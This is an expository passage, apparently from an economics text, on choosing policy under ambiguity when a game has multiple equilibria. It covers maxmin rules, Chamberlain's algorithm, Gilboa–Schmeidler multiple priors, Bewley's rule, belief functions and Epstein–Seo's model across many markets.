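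The gap between Bayes and maxmin rules can make numerical methods fail, because they usually stop near the least favourable distribution rather than exactly at it. Suppose that at η = 1 a program returns q = 0.43 instead of 3/7 (about 0.4286). The best achievable payoff against 0.43 is 4.3, only 0.014 above the true value, but the unique best reply is now A, whose guarantee is 0. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, found a failure of this kind in a treatment-choice problem. Their method can avoid it by searching directly over the decision maker's own lotteries. With I rules whose losses lie between 0 and M, it needs 2M² ln(I)/ε² steps, rounded up, to come within ε of the best guarantee. For the two policies and ε = 0.1, that is 13,863 very small steps.

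*Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent* (2026) deals with estimating the mean of a normal distribution when it must lie in a bounded interval. In this problem, the Bayes rules against a sequence of computed priors do approach minimax performance. An estimate can shift gradually as the prior shifts, whereas the policymaker's best reply jumps from B to A at 3/7.

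### When randomising helps

The lottery helps because q is the same whichever policy the policymaker draws, and no single q is the worst case for both. Randomising adds nothing when one policy is a best reply to the least favourable distribution and has its worst case at that distribution, as B does at η = 0.4.

The lottery also adds nothing if the firms see which policy she has drawn and may select a different equilibrium under each. Although neither policy affects their payoffs, the firms could use the announcement as a sunspot signal. Nature can then choose one q for A and another for B. At η = 1 the worst cases are 0 under A and 2 under B, so the lottery guarantees only 0x + 2(1 − x), which is highest when she never chooses A.

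The same is true of any designer whose options have separate sets of equilibria. If s assigns an equilibrium to each option, a lottery that gives option a probability x(a) guarantees

min over s of Σ x(a) · u(a, s(a)) = Σ x(a) · G(a)

and an average of guarantees cannot exceed the largest of them.

This argument requires the players to see the option before they act. The designer in the earlier example earns 10 if both firms enter and can spend 1 on a promise to any firm that enters alone. Suppose the promise repays such a firm twice its cost, and the firms know she makes it with probability y but cannot see whether she has. A firm with cost c that enters alone expects 2cy − c, which is positive if y is above ½. Each firm then prefers to enter whatever the other does. The designer's expected payoff is 10 − y, which is almost 9.5 if y is just above ½, compared with 9 if she always makes the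 promise.

Randomising also requires commitment. If the policymaker's lottery selects A, her policy guarantees 0, while B would guarantee 2. If she then applies the same rule again, she will want to switch to B. A policymaker who always switches ends up with B every time, so her guarantee falls back to 2.

Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, gave sufficient conditions for replacing a randomised rule with a non-randomised one. Irrelevant variation in the data can sometimes replace deliberate randomisation. For example, if the policymaker were to observe a measurement uniform on [0, 1] and unrelated to the firms, she could choose A whenever it fell below 2/7.

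### Chamberlain's algorithm

With two policies, anyone can find the least favourable distribution by drawing two lines. When there are many distributions and the decision depends on data, the search has to be numerical. Chamberlain motivates the problem with Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for multiple priors but solves it in terms of risk, so the decision maker now minimises and Nature maximises. The method has four steps:

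1. Choose a finite list of distributions and give each a weight.
2. Find the Bayes rule against the weighted mixture, and calculate its risk.
3. Adjust the weights to make this risk as high as possible.
4. Check that the resulting rule has the same, maximal, risk under every distribution with positive weight.

Step 2 is manageable if the decision maker may use any function of the data. She can take each sample separately, update the weights by Bayes' theorem, and pick the action with the lowest expected loss.

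Step 3 is a concave programme, which means it maximises a concave function. The risk of any fixed rule is a linear function of the weights. The risk of the best rule is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave. Any local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so a search that keeps increasing the best rule's risk will reach the highest value. The search does this by moving weight towards distributions under which the current rule does badly.

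The finite list usually leaves out some distributions that the decision maker considers possible. Adding them would give Nature more choice, so the risk from step 3 is a lower bound on the true minimax risk. For an upper bound, she can take any rule and find its highest risk over the full set, since the minimax rule must do at least as well. If the bounds are close, she knows that her rule's highest risk is close to the minimax risk, even if she never finds the minimax rule.

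Chamberlain's application is a model of earnings over time. Each year, a person's earnings (in logs, after allowing for age and education) depend on a lasting personal component, a new shock, and the previous year's figure multiplied by γ. The task is to estimate γ, which measures persistence, from two years of data on 100 people. A second parameter, λ, is the spread of the personal component relative to that of the shocks. One fixed prior covers the remaining parameters.

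Chamberlain used 120 combinations of γ and λ, each between roughly 0 and 1.4. The minimax root mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of the estimation error, was 0.115. The least favourable prior gave no weight to 69 combinations and negligible weight to 5 more. Across the other 46, this error ranged only from 0.1149 to 0.1151, so the equal-risk condition held almost exactly.

Chamberlain obtained the upper bound using maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Its largest error over the whole parameter space was 0.132, so the minimax error is between 0.115 and 0.132. The computed minimax estimator did better over the rectangle from which the 120 combinations came, with a largest error of 0.117, but its error sometimes exceeded 0.132 outside the rectangle. Its guarantee does not cover parameter values that Chamberlain left out.

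A second exercise used real earnings data on 100 high-school graduates over nine years. Chamberlain restricted γ and λ to a small rectangle around their maximum likelihood estimates and used 70 combinations. The minimax error was 0.033, while the error of maximum likelihood ranged from 0.035 to 0.039. Maximum likelihood was therefore slightly worse everywhere in the rectangle, and Chamberlain concluded that there was little room for improvement. The comparison treats the rectangle as fixed, although its position depends on the data.

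Neither exercise involves a game. To apply the method to multiple equilibria, the analyst would list the distributions that extreme selection mechanisms produce. The entry game has two such distributions, one where firms never settle on entry and one where they settle on it whenever they can.

### Why the least favourable distribution is not a forecast

The least favourable distribution depends on the policymaker's payoffs, which a forecast of the firms' behaviour should not. Suppose that at η = 1 policy A yields 1,000 instead of 10 if both firms enter. Nothing about the firms has changed, but the least favourable q falls from 3/7 to about 0.006. The probability with which she should choose A also falls, from 2/7 to about 0.004, because even a tiny chance of 1,000 makes up for B's low payoff when the firms enter. Her guarantee rises to about 5.98.

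The least favourable prior in Chamberlain's first exercise also reflects the decision problem. Most of its weight lies along a diagonal on which γ falls as λ rises. Similar earnings in both years may come from persistent shocks or from lasting personal differences, and two years of data are barely enough to distinguish the two. The prior is concentrated where estimation is hard, so its shape is not evidence that real earnings behave that way.

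Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, give an example from law enforcement in which an auditor uses employers' responses to fictitious job applications to decide which employers to investigate for racial discrimination. In their preferred model, 17% of employers discriminate, but many other patterns of behaviour also fit the experimental data. They use linear programming to find the highest risk of various auditing rules over all these patterns. A minimax auditor investigates more employers than one who is certain of the preferred model, because she is mainly worried about overlooking a very large number of employers who each discriminate a little, whether or not she thinks this pattern is likely.

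The least favourable distribution can still be a reasonable belief. Chamberlain cites the statistician I. J. Good's argument that a minimax solution is reasonable as long as the set contains only reasonable distributions. If a sensible person could hold each prior in the set, she could also hold a mixture of them, and a Bayesian with that mixture could choose the maxmin rule. The policymaker could defend q = 3/7 in this way if she found it plausible that both firms enter about 43% of the time. She would find it harder to explain why she changed her estimate to 0.6% when policy A became more valuable.

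## Gilboa and Schmeidler's multiple priors

Wald made only a modest case for planning against the worst distribution. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) derived the same rule from conditions on a person's choices. They proved that anyone who meets these conditions values each option by its lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions. Economists call this model multiple priors, or maxmin expected utility. The paper's journal version appeared in 1989.

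### Ellsberg's urns

Gilboa and Schmeidler start from a two-urn version of Ellsberg's experiment. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the other holds 100 in an unknown mix. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but would rather bet on the known urn. No single prior fits this preference, for the same reason as in the earlier example with a sure payment of ½.

A second experiment shows which principle these people violate. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, describe an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are yellow or green in an unknown mix. Four bets pay as follows:

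| Bet | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Yellow** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Red or green** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Yellow or green** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

People tend to prefer "red" to "yellow" but prefer "yellow or green" to "red or green", because they know the odds of the bets they choose. "Red or green" is "red" with an extra payment of 1 on green, and "yellow or green" is "yellow" with the same extra payment. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility from axioms that included the "sure-thing principle", by which a payment that two options share cannot affect the choice between them. Someone who prefers "red" to "yellow" should therefore prefer "red or green" to "yellow or green".

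No single prior fits these choices, since the first requires red to be more probable than yellow and the second requires the opposite. A set of priors that allows yellow any probability from 0 to 2/3 does fit them, because the lowest expected payoffs of the four bets are then 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

### The axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler use a framework from Anscombe and Aumann (1963). The options are acts. An act f gives the person a lottery f(s) in each state s, and she knows the odds of every lottery. The mixture αf + (1 − α)g gives her, in each state, f's lottery with probability α and g's with probability 1 − α. Write f ≽ g if she likes f at least as much as g, f ≻ g if she strictly prefers it, and f ~ g if she is indifferent. The axioms are:

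1. Weak order: she can compare any two acts, and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h.
2. Certainty independence: if h gives the same lottery in every state, then f ≻ g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h, for every α strictly between 0 and 1.
3. Continuity: if f ≻ g ≻ h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of them is worse.
4. Monotonicity: if she likes f(s) at least as much as g(s) in every state, then f ≽ g.
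5. Uncertainty aversion: if f ~ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≽ f.
6. Non-degeneracy: she is not indifferent between all acts.

Ordinary expected utility requires full independence, which is the second axiom with h allowed to be any act. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging. In the three-colour urn, suppose a person mixes each of the first two bets equally with a bet on green. The bet on red then goes from known to unknown odds and the bet on yellow from unknown to known, which gives her a reason to reverse her preference. Mixing with a constant h cannot have this effect, and Gilboa and Marinacci compare it to changing the unit of measurement.

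The theorem states that a preference satisfies the first five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a closed, convex, non-empty set C of probability distributions such that

f ≽ g exactly when min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] ≥ min over P in C of E_P[u(g)]

where E_P is the expected value under P. The utility function is unique apart from its unit and zero point. If the sixth axiom also holds, C is unique too.

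In the proof, the value of an act is a function of its payoffs in each state, measured in utility. By certainty independence, doubling every payoff doubles the value, and adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the value. Uncertainty aversion then makes the function concave, so for any act there is a linear function that equals the value at that act and is at least the value at every other act. Its weights are probabilities, because monotonicity ensures that they are not negative and they sum to 1 since a sure payoff of k has value k. C consists of these distributions for all acts, together with their mixtures and limits.

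### Hedging in one market

We could infer the policymaker's set from her choices in the entry game in the same way. Suppose she values a bet that pays 1 if both firms enter at 0.2, and a bet that pays 1 if neither enters at 0.5. The first value is the lowest q in her set, and the second is 1 minus the highest q, so C runs from 0.2 to 0.5. Policy A is then worth 10 × 0.2 = 2 to her, and policy B 6 − 4 × 0.5 = 4.

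With a single prior, the values of the two bets would add up to 1. Hers add up to only 0.7 because she values each bet at a different q. If she holds half of each bet, she gets ½ whatever the firms do. The average of the two separate values is 0.35, so hedging adds 0.15. More generally, if C runs from l to h, the average is (l + 1 − h)/2 and hedging adds (h − l)/2, half the width of C.

The lottery between policies A and B at η = 1 was a hedge of this kind, since it yielded 30/7 on average whether or not the firms entered. If she could divide her budget between the policies and each paid in proportion to its share, she could put 2/7 into A and get the same protection without a lottery. (Having many markets creates other opportunities to hedge, because the firms may select differently in each.)

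The two bets also show why full independence allows only one prior. Subtracting 0.3 from both payoffs of the bet on "neither enters" lowers its value to 0.2, which makes her indifferent between it and the bet on entry. Under full independence, an equal mixture of the bet on entry and the reduced bet would be no better than the reduced bet mixed with itself, which is worth 0.2. But the first mixture pays 0.35 for certain. For a general interval it pays (l + h)/2, which equals l only if l = h. The same argument works for any event in a larger problem, so each event must have a single probability. Gilboa and Marinacci state that C contains just one prior if and only if full independence holds.

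### Where the set comes from

The formula is Wald's, but the set has a different origin. Wald's statistician starts with a set of distributions that might have produced the data. Gilboa and Schmeidler infer C from a person's choices, much as economists infer a utility function. They point out that if C is the statistician's set, their axioms support Wald's rule, but the axioms do not require the two sets to be the same. At η = 0.64, the theory of the entry game allows any q from 0 to 0.64. A policymaker who uses this whole interval satisfies the axioms, but so do one who uses only 0.2 to 0.5 and a Bayesian who is sure that q is 0.3.

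The axioms therefore justify taking a minimum over some set, but not over all the equilibria the theory allows. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) make the missing step explicit in *Attitude toward imprecise information*. In their model a person ranks pairs (P, f), where P is the set of distributions her information allows and f is an act, so she can compare the same bet under better and worse information. Under axioms close to Gilboa and Schmeidler's, she values a pair by the lowest expected utility of f over a set φ(P), where φ describes how she turns information into the set she uses.

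Two further axioms keep φ(P) inside P. Under the first, she maximizes expected utility when P contains a single distribution. Under the second, if f is at least as good as g under every distribution in P, then f is at least as good as g when she knows only P. The set φ(P) can still be anything from a single distribution to all of P, and Gajdos and colleagues describe using all of P as extreme pessimism. Under an additional axiom, one person is more averse to imprecise information than another exactly when her φ(P) always contains the other's.

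They also derive a simple special case with a single parameter, ε, between 0 and 1:

value of (P, f) = ε × (lowest expected utility over P) + (1 − ε) × (expected utility at the centre of P)

For an interval, the centre is the midpoint. At η = 1 the midpoint is q = ½, where policy A yields 5 and policy B yields 4. Their guarantees are 0 and 2. If the policymaker must pick one policy outright, the values are

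- Policy A: 5(1 − ε)
- Policy B: 2ε + 4(1 − ε) = 4 − 2ε

She chooses A if ε is below 1/3 and B if it is above. Two policymakers who accept the same theory of the game, and agree that it allows every q from 0 to 1, can still choose differently. At η = 0.64 both would choose B, because it is better at the midpoint and in the worst case.

Once the policymaker has chosen a solution concept, the game determines the set of possibilities, and her attitude determines how much of that set she guards against. The maxmin rule of the earlier sections is the case ε = 1. It is the most cautious choice, but smaller values of ε give extra weight to a midpoint that has no basis in the game. At ε = 0 she is a Bayesian who assumes that firms settle on entry in half the cases that allow it.

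She may also have partial information about selection. A set of priors can express more of this information than a list of the lowest probability of each event, which Schmeidler used in an earlier model. In the entry game, it is enough to list the lowest probabilities, which are 0 for "both enter" and 1 − η for "neither enters". But suppose that one firm may enter alone, and she knows only that joint entry is at least twice as likely as entry by one firm. The list then implies that entry by one firm has probability at most 1/3, but still allows it to be 1/3 when joint entry has probability 0. Gilboa and Marinacci use an example with this structure to show why general sets of priors are useful.

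### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

Certainty independence is weaker than full independence but still restrictive. It implies that adding 100 to the payoffs of both policies in both outcomes cannot change the policymaker's choice, even though she might be willing to take more chances when her payoff is higher whatever happens. Less extreme criteria, such as smooth ambiguity, can allow her choice to change.

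Uncertainty aversion is more controversial. For a Bayesian, a mixture of two equally good acts is exactly as good as either. She can also argue that the unknown urn is no worse than the known one, because a person who tosses a fair coin to choose which colour to bet on wins with probability ½ whatever the urn contains. Someone who is averse to ambiguity can agree that the coin makes the combination of the two bets worth ½, as a hedge does, without having to conclude that each bet is worth ½ by itself.

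The Bayesian could add that ½ is the natural prior for each colour because black and red are symmetric, but Gilboa and Marinacci reply that most real problems have no such symmetry. People know too much to treat all possibilities alike, but not enough to settle on one distribution. In equilibrium selection, for example, "both enter" and "neither enters" differ in ways that could affect how firms coordinate, but the policymaker does not know by how much.

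Without symmetry, a single prior can be arbitrary. Gilboa and Marinacci entered the same medical details for a fictional couple into five online heart disease risk calculators. The estimates ranged from 25% to 53% for the husband and from 11% to 27% for the wife. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue that it can be more rational to admit that one lacks the information to form a prior than to pretend to have one. They see rationality as a compromise between consistency and being able to justify one's beliefs. They find Savage's axioms less compelling when an analyst has constructed the states. This seems to apply to the designer's problem, where each state is a function that assigns an equilibrium to every option.

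The argument is stronger against a single prior than for a particular set of priors. A policymaker who uses the interval from 0.2 to 0.5 has to justify two numbers instead of one. She can more easily defend the whole interval from 0 to η, since she derived it from the game. But the lack of a justified prior does not by itself show that she should judge each policy by its worst case.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, deny that Ellsberg's choices are rational. They borrow a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler's later work, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone explains the analysis to her without giving her new information. They believe people would regret Ellsberg's choices once they saw what such preferences lead to when decisions come in stages.

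Their working paper, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), has an example with an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown mix. For a fee of 3, a person can arrange to receive 10 if the ball is yellow. She then learns whether it is yellow. If it is not, she bets on black or red and wins 10 if she is right. Suppose she makes the best plan at the start and keeps to it. Her guarantees are:

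| | Bet on black | Bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay the fee** | 1/3 | 11/3 |
| **Do not pay** | 10/3 | 0 |

She pays the fee and, if the ball is not yellow, bets on red. If the fee were above 10/3, she would not pay it and would bet on black. Yet by the time she bets, the fee no longer matters and she knows the same things about the ball in both cases. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard this as the familiar mistake of letting a sunk cost affect a decision. (If she reconsiders her plan when she learns about the ball, she may abandon it, which is a general difficulty with updating sets of priors.)

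Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, answers that no principle of rationality requires everyone to find such choices embarrassing. A theory that allows every attitude to ambiguity must give up at least one of two attractive properties: that people stick to their plans, and that they consider only what can still happen. Siniscalchi shares some of the misgivings about giving up the second, and defends a theory that gives up the first, in which a person foresees that she will change her mind and plans around it. She may even turn down free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this information aversion, while Siniscalchi sees a trade-off between the value of information and the value of commitment.

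Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, concedes more, agreeing that the existing theories do not show Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to ambiguity. He proposes that a rational person should aim for robustness rather than avoiding ambiguity. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit Gilboa, Schmeidler and others with exposing a weakness in the Bayesian approach, which does not explain what makes a belief reasonable.

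The sunk-cost example has little direct bearing on a policymaker who chooses once between A and B and learns nothing in between. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would reject this defence, because they think a theory of rational choice must hold in every setting. They also suggest that people prefer known odds because, in ordinary life, someone else can often manipulate unknown ones. Caution makes sense against an opponent, but people mistakenly apply it to urns too. By this reasoning, a seller has good grounds to fear an equilibrium in which bidders collude, since they profit at her expense. The outside policymaker has weaker grounds for fear, because the two firms gain nothing by disappointing her.

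### Bewley's rule

Truman Bewley kept the set of priors but gave up the assumption that a person can compare any two options. Gilboa and Marinacci present a version of the model in which

f ≽ g exactly when E_P[u(f)] ≥ E_P[u(g)] for every P in C

If one option has higher expected utility under some priors and lower under others, she cannot rank the two. Under Bewley's rule, she keeps the status quo unless the alternative has higher expected utility under every prior.

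In the two-policy example, A's expected payoff minus B's is 14q − 6. If her set is the whole interval from 0 to η, the rule recommends:

| | A's payoff minus B's | Status quo is A | Status quo is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **η = 0.4** | −6 to −0.4 | Move to B | Keep B |
| **η = 0.64** | −6 to 2.96 | Keep A | Keep B |

The maxmin rule chooses B in all four cases, so the two rules disagree only when A is the status quo and η = 0.64. A policymaker who has inherited the road keeps it, because it might be better by as much as 2.96. She would still keep it if B yielded 2 more in both outcomes. If she had inherited the public service, she would keep that instead, even though the payoffs and her information about the firms would be the same.

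Gilboa and Marinacci think that this may describe organisations fairly well, but note that many people consider it less than rational. They also describe a way to combine unanimity and maxmin, using the same set of priors for both. The policymaker follows unanimity where it gives an answer, as at η = 0.4, and maxmin where it gives none but she still has to choose, as at η = 0.64.

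## Policy for many markets when selection is unknown

Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, the policymaker chooses her own set of priors. With a single market, she could take the whole interval from 0 to η. But an entry policy usually covers many markets, and firms in different towns may settle on different equilibria, so she needs a set of distributions over whole sequences of outcomes. Epstein and Seo (2015) construct such a set using a belief function.

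### Belief functions and their cores

A belief function ν (nu) gives each event the probability that the model forces it to happen, whatever the selection:

ν(A) = probability that every equilibrium lies in A

The probability comes from the firms' costs. In the entry game, ν(both) = 0, because "both enter" is never the only equilibrium, and ν(neither) = 1 − η. One of the two outcomes always happens, so ν(both or neither) = 1. But ν(both) + ν(neither) is only 1 − η, because the model does not determine how the remaining η is divided between them. Economists call a non-additive measure of this kind a capacity.

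The core of ν is the set of ordinary probability distributions P with P(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A. In the entry game this requires "neither enters" to have probability at least 1 − η, which recovers the policymaker's candidate set, [0, η]. Galichon and Henry (2011), in *Set Identification in Models with Multiple Equilibria*, proved more generally that when players use pure strategies, the core contains exactly the distributions that some selection mechanism can produce. It is easy to show that every such distribution is in the core, because if every equilibrium lies in A, the outcome does too whichever one the players select, so P(A) cannot be below ν(A). *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) points out that the substantive part is the converse, that each distribution in the core comes from some selection mechanism.

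The definition must cover every event, not just every single outcome. Suppose a game has four outcomes, and the equilibria are w and x in half of all cases and y and z in the other half. No single outcome is ever forced, and none can have probability above ½. Those limits alone would allow w and x to have probability ½ each, with y and z never occurring. The condition ν({y, z}) = ½ rules this out.

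### The Choquet integral

The Choquet integral extends expected value to non-additive measures. To calculate it, start with the lowest payoff. Then, for each step up to a higher payoff, add the size of the step multiplied by ν of getting at least that much. For the two policies this gives

- Policy A: 0 + 10 × ν(both) = 0
- Policy B: 2 + 4 × ν(neither) = 2 + 4(1 − η) = 6 − 4η

These are the guarantees from before. The Choquet integral always equals the lowest expected payoff over the core. For any distribution P in the core, the expected payoff can be built up in the same steps as the integral, with P in place of ν. Since P is never smaller than ν, the expected payoff is never below the integral. The two are equal under the distribution that results when the players always select the policymaker's worst equilibrium. That equilibrium gives a payoff of at least t exactly when all the equilibria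 do, so the probability of a payoff of at least t under this distribution equals its value under ν.

The equality can fail when there are mixed equilibria. A mixed equilibrium is a distribution over outcomes, so the model attaches a set of distributions to each pair of costs, and a capacity cannot always describe such a set. Let η = 0.64 and suppose both firms have a cost of 0.4. In the mixed equilibrium each firm enters with probability ½, and each of the four outcomes has probability ¼. Consider a bet that pays 1 if only firm 2 enters, −1 if only firm 1 enters, and 0 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 0 in all three equilibria, so its guarantee is 0.

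A capacity records only the lowest probability of each event. That probability is ¾ for "firm 1 does not enter alone" and 0 for "firm 2 enters alone", so the Choquet integral is −1 + ¾ + 0 = −¼. The capacity omits the fact that the two firms are equally likely to enter alone.

Galichon and Henry showed that a capacity is still enough for mixed strategies in Shapley regular games. Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari (2011), in *Sharp Identification Regions in Models with Convex Moment Predictions*, give a method that does not need a capacity. With this method, the policymaker finds the equilibrium with the lowest expected payoff at each pair of costs and averages these payoffs over the costs. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), such averages are easy to compute even where the full set of distributions is not. Epstein and Seo consider only pure strategies, so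 they can use ν.

### From one market to many

Suppose η is the same in every market and costs are independent across markets. For any costs, the possible outcomes are all combinations of equilibria, one from each market. The belief function for the whole sequence of markets, ν^∞, assigns each event the probability that it contains all of these combinations.

At η = 0.4, two markets can differ in what they leave open:

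| Markets with two equilibria | Probability |
|---|---|
| **None** | 0.36 |
| **Only the first** | 0.24 |
| **Only the second** | 0.24 |
| **Both** | 0.16 |

Where both markets have two equilibria, the core allows any joint distribution over the four combinations. Joint entry can therefore be common in one market and absent from the other, and outcomes in the two markets can be related in any way. Suppose the probability that both firms enter is 0.2 in each market. If the markets were independent, both firms would enter both markets with probability 0.04. The core allows this probability to be anything from 0 to 0.16.

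A Bayesian would normally rule most of this out. A distribution over sequences is exchangeable if relabelling the markets does not change any probability. In 1937 the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that such a distribution must have the form

P = ∫ ℓ^∞ dμ(ℓ)

where ℓ is a probability distribution for a single market, ℓ^∞ describes independent draws from ℓ in every market, and μ (mu) is a prior over ℓ. In the entry game, a Bayesian who treats the markets symmetrically therefore acts as if joint entry had the same probability q in every market, independently, and as if only the value of q were unknown.

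Epstein and Seo (2010), in *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry*, object that this conclusion is too strong. A policymaker may have no reason to distinguish between markets simply because she knows little about any of them, which is not evidence that they are alike. Epstein and Seo cite the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf, who complain that studies of economic growth apply one statistical model to all countries although nobody can list every way in which countries differ.

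Their 2015 model therefore keeps the symmetry but weakens the independence axiom that a Bayesian satisfies. Epstein and Seo assume that:

1. The policymaker values each policy by its Choquet integral with respect to some belief function over sequences.
2. She is indifferent between any bet and the same bet with the markets relabelled (Exchangeability).
3. If bets A and A′ depend on different markets from bet B, she prefers A to A′ exactly when she prefers half of A plus half of B to half of A′ plus half of B (Weak Orthogonal Independence).

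The paper concedes that the first assumption is not entirely satisfactory, because it describes a formula rather than behaviour. The third assumption matters most. It implies that bets on separate markets cannot hedge each other, though bets on the same market can.

They proved that these assumptions hold if and only if the value of a policy f is

U(f) = ∫ V_ν(f) dμ(ν)

where V_ν(f) is the Choquet integral of f with respect to ν^∞, and μ is a unique prior over belief functions for a single market. In the entry game each value of η has its own belief function, so μ is simply a prior over η. The policymaker averages over η as a Bayesian would. For each η, she then assumes the worst about selection, both within each market and across markets. If every belief function that μ allows is an ordinary probability, the formula reduces to de Finetti's.

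The average is also a guarantee over one large set, because the core of a weighted average of belief functions is the weighted average of their cores. For example, if η is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, q in a single market can be anything from 0 to 0.6. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) uses the same fact about cores in another setting.

### How her choices differ from a Bayesian's

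At η = 0.4, a bet that pays 1 if neither firm enters is worth 0.6, and a bet that pays 1 if both enter is worth 0. Suppose she holds half of each. If both bets are on the same market, she gets ½ for certain. If they are on different markets, Weak Orthogonal Independence makes the combination worth the average of the separate values:

½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0 = 0.3

In the worst case, the firms in the first market enter whenever they can and those in the second never do. De Finetti's Bayesian values each combination at 0.5. For any q, the chance that neither firm enters in one market and the chance that both enter in the other add up to 1.

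This affects how she should spread her policies across markets. At η = 1, putting 2/7 of each market's budget into policy A and the rest into B guarantees 30/7 per market, as before. Suppose she instead gives the whole budget to A in 2/7 of the markets and to B in the rest. The firms may then stay out wherever she chose A and enter wherever she chose B, so she guarantees only 2/7 × 0 + 5/7 × 2 = 10/7 (about 1.43) per market, less than the 2 guaranteed by choosing B everywhere.

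Epstein and Seo find the same pattern in investment. If a share's lowest expected return is no better than a safe asset's return and its highest is no worse, an investor with these preferences neither buys the share nor bets against it, however many other shares are on offer. Under expected utility, staying out of a share is optimal only if the parameters take exact values.

Bets that share a market can still hedge each other. The example of unknown correlation needs a game in which entry is sometimes forced. Let "both enter" and "neither enters" each be the only equilibrium 30% of the time, so that ν is 0.3 for each, and let both be equilibria the remaining 40% of the time. One bet pays 1 if markets 1 and 2 have the same outcome. It is certain to pay only if the model forces the same outcome in both markets, so it is worth 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. A bet that markets 1 and 3 have the same outcome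 is also worth 0.18.

Taking half of each bet is worth 0.216. The gain comes from cases in which market 1 has two equilibria while the model forces different outcomes in markets 2 and 3. Whichever equilibrium the firms select in market 1, its outcome matches that of exactly one other market, and she gets ½. These cases have probability 0.4 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.072, so they add 0.036. A Bayesian with exchangeable beliefs would see no gain, since both bets and the combination have the same expected payoff.

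Forecasts change too. Suppose she knows that η = 0.4 and must predict the share of markets that both firms will enter, with a penalty equal to the squared error. The forecasts below follow from formulas in Epstein and Seo's 2013 draft. The second row is for someone who considers every q from 0 to 0.4 but is sure that the same q applies independently in all markets.

| | One market | Two markets | Very many markets |
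|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection unrestricted across markets** | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| **Same unknown q in every market** | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

A Bayesian would give the same forecast in every column. The two cautious forecasters agree when there is a single market, because they consider the same values of q there, and when there are very many. Epstein and Seo attribute their disagreement in the middle column to concern about correlation between markets.

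### Learning about η but not about selection

The policymaker may have data from other markets. Given q, the probability of a particular sample of n markets, k of them with joint entry, is qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. But for any given η, q can lie anywhere between 0 and η, so each η implies a range of likelihoods instead of a single one, and she cannot apply Bayes' theorem directly.

Epstein and Seo's solution is to average over the range. She chooses weights for the values of q that each η allows, and uses the average likelihood to update μ. The weights are subjective, like the prior. (Bayesian econometricians also use likelihoods of this form to estimate models with several equilibria.) Equal weights give

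L(η) = (1/η) ∫₀^η qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dq

The factor 1/η makes the probabilities of all possible samples add up to 1. The formula in the 2015 paper omits this factor, so its probabilities add up to η. Alternatively, she could put all the weight on q = η/2, which gives the likelihood (η/2)ᵏ(1 − η/2)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

After one market, the two likelihoods agree. Both give joint entry a probability of η/2. With more data they lead to very different conclusions. Suppose she starts by giving η = 0.4 and η = 0.8 a probability of ½ each, and that joint entry occurs in 20% of an unlimited number of markets:

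| Likelihood | Final probability of η = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| **Fixed at η/2** | 1 |
| **Uniform average** | 2/3 |
| **Uniform average without the factor 1/η** | 1/2 |

With the likelihood fixed at η/2, she concludes that η is twice the observed frequency. With the uniform average, both values of η are compatible with a frequency of 20%, and she shifts towards 0.4 only because of the factor 1/η, which makes a frequency near 20% twice as likely when q is spread over the shorter interval. With a prior over all values of η from 0 to 1 and the uniform average, she would eventually rule out values below 0.2 but none above it.

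She appears to learn more from the first likelihood, but only because she has assumed that firms settle on entry in half the cases that allow it. She wanted to avoid such assumptions about selection, and this one affects her inference even though she still allows every selection when she values policies.

The rule rests on two assumptions about her preferences after she sees the data. The first is that she ignores possible outcomes that did not occur. The second is a weak form of dynamic consistency, which requires that if she would prefer one policy for the remaining markets after every possible sample, she also prefers it before seeing the sample. This second condition applies only when the sampled markets do not affect her payoff. Epstein and Seo's *Symmetry or Dynamic Consistency?* (2010) describes a stark trade-off between full dynamic consistency, symmetric treatment of markets and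 ambiguity. In the 2013 draft, replacing the weak condition with the full one reduces the model to de Finetti's.

She also needs a prior over η, and Epstein and Seo suggest a way to find one. She asks herself what she would pay for a bet that returns 1 if the long-run share of markets with joint entry is at most 0.4. If η is at most 0.4, she is sure to win. If η is higher, the worst selection pushes the share above 0.4, so the bet is worth nothing. The amount she would pay is therefore her probability that η is at most 0.4.

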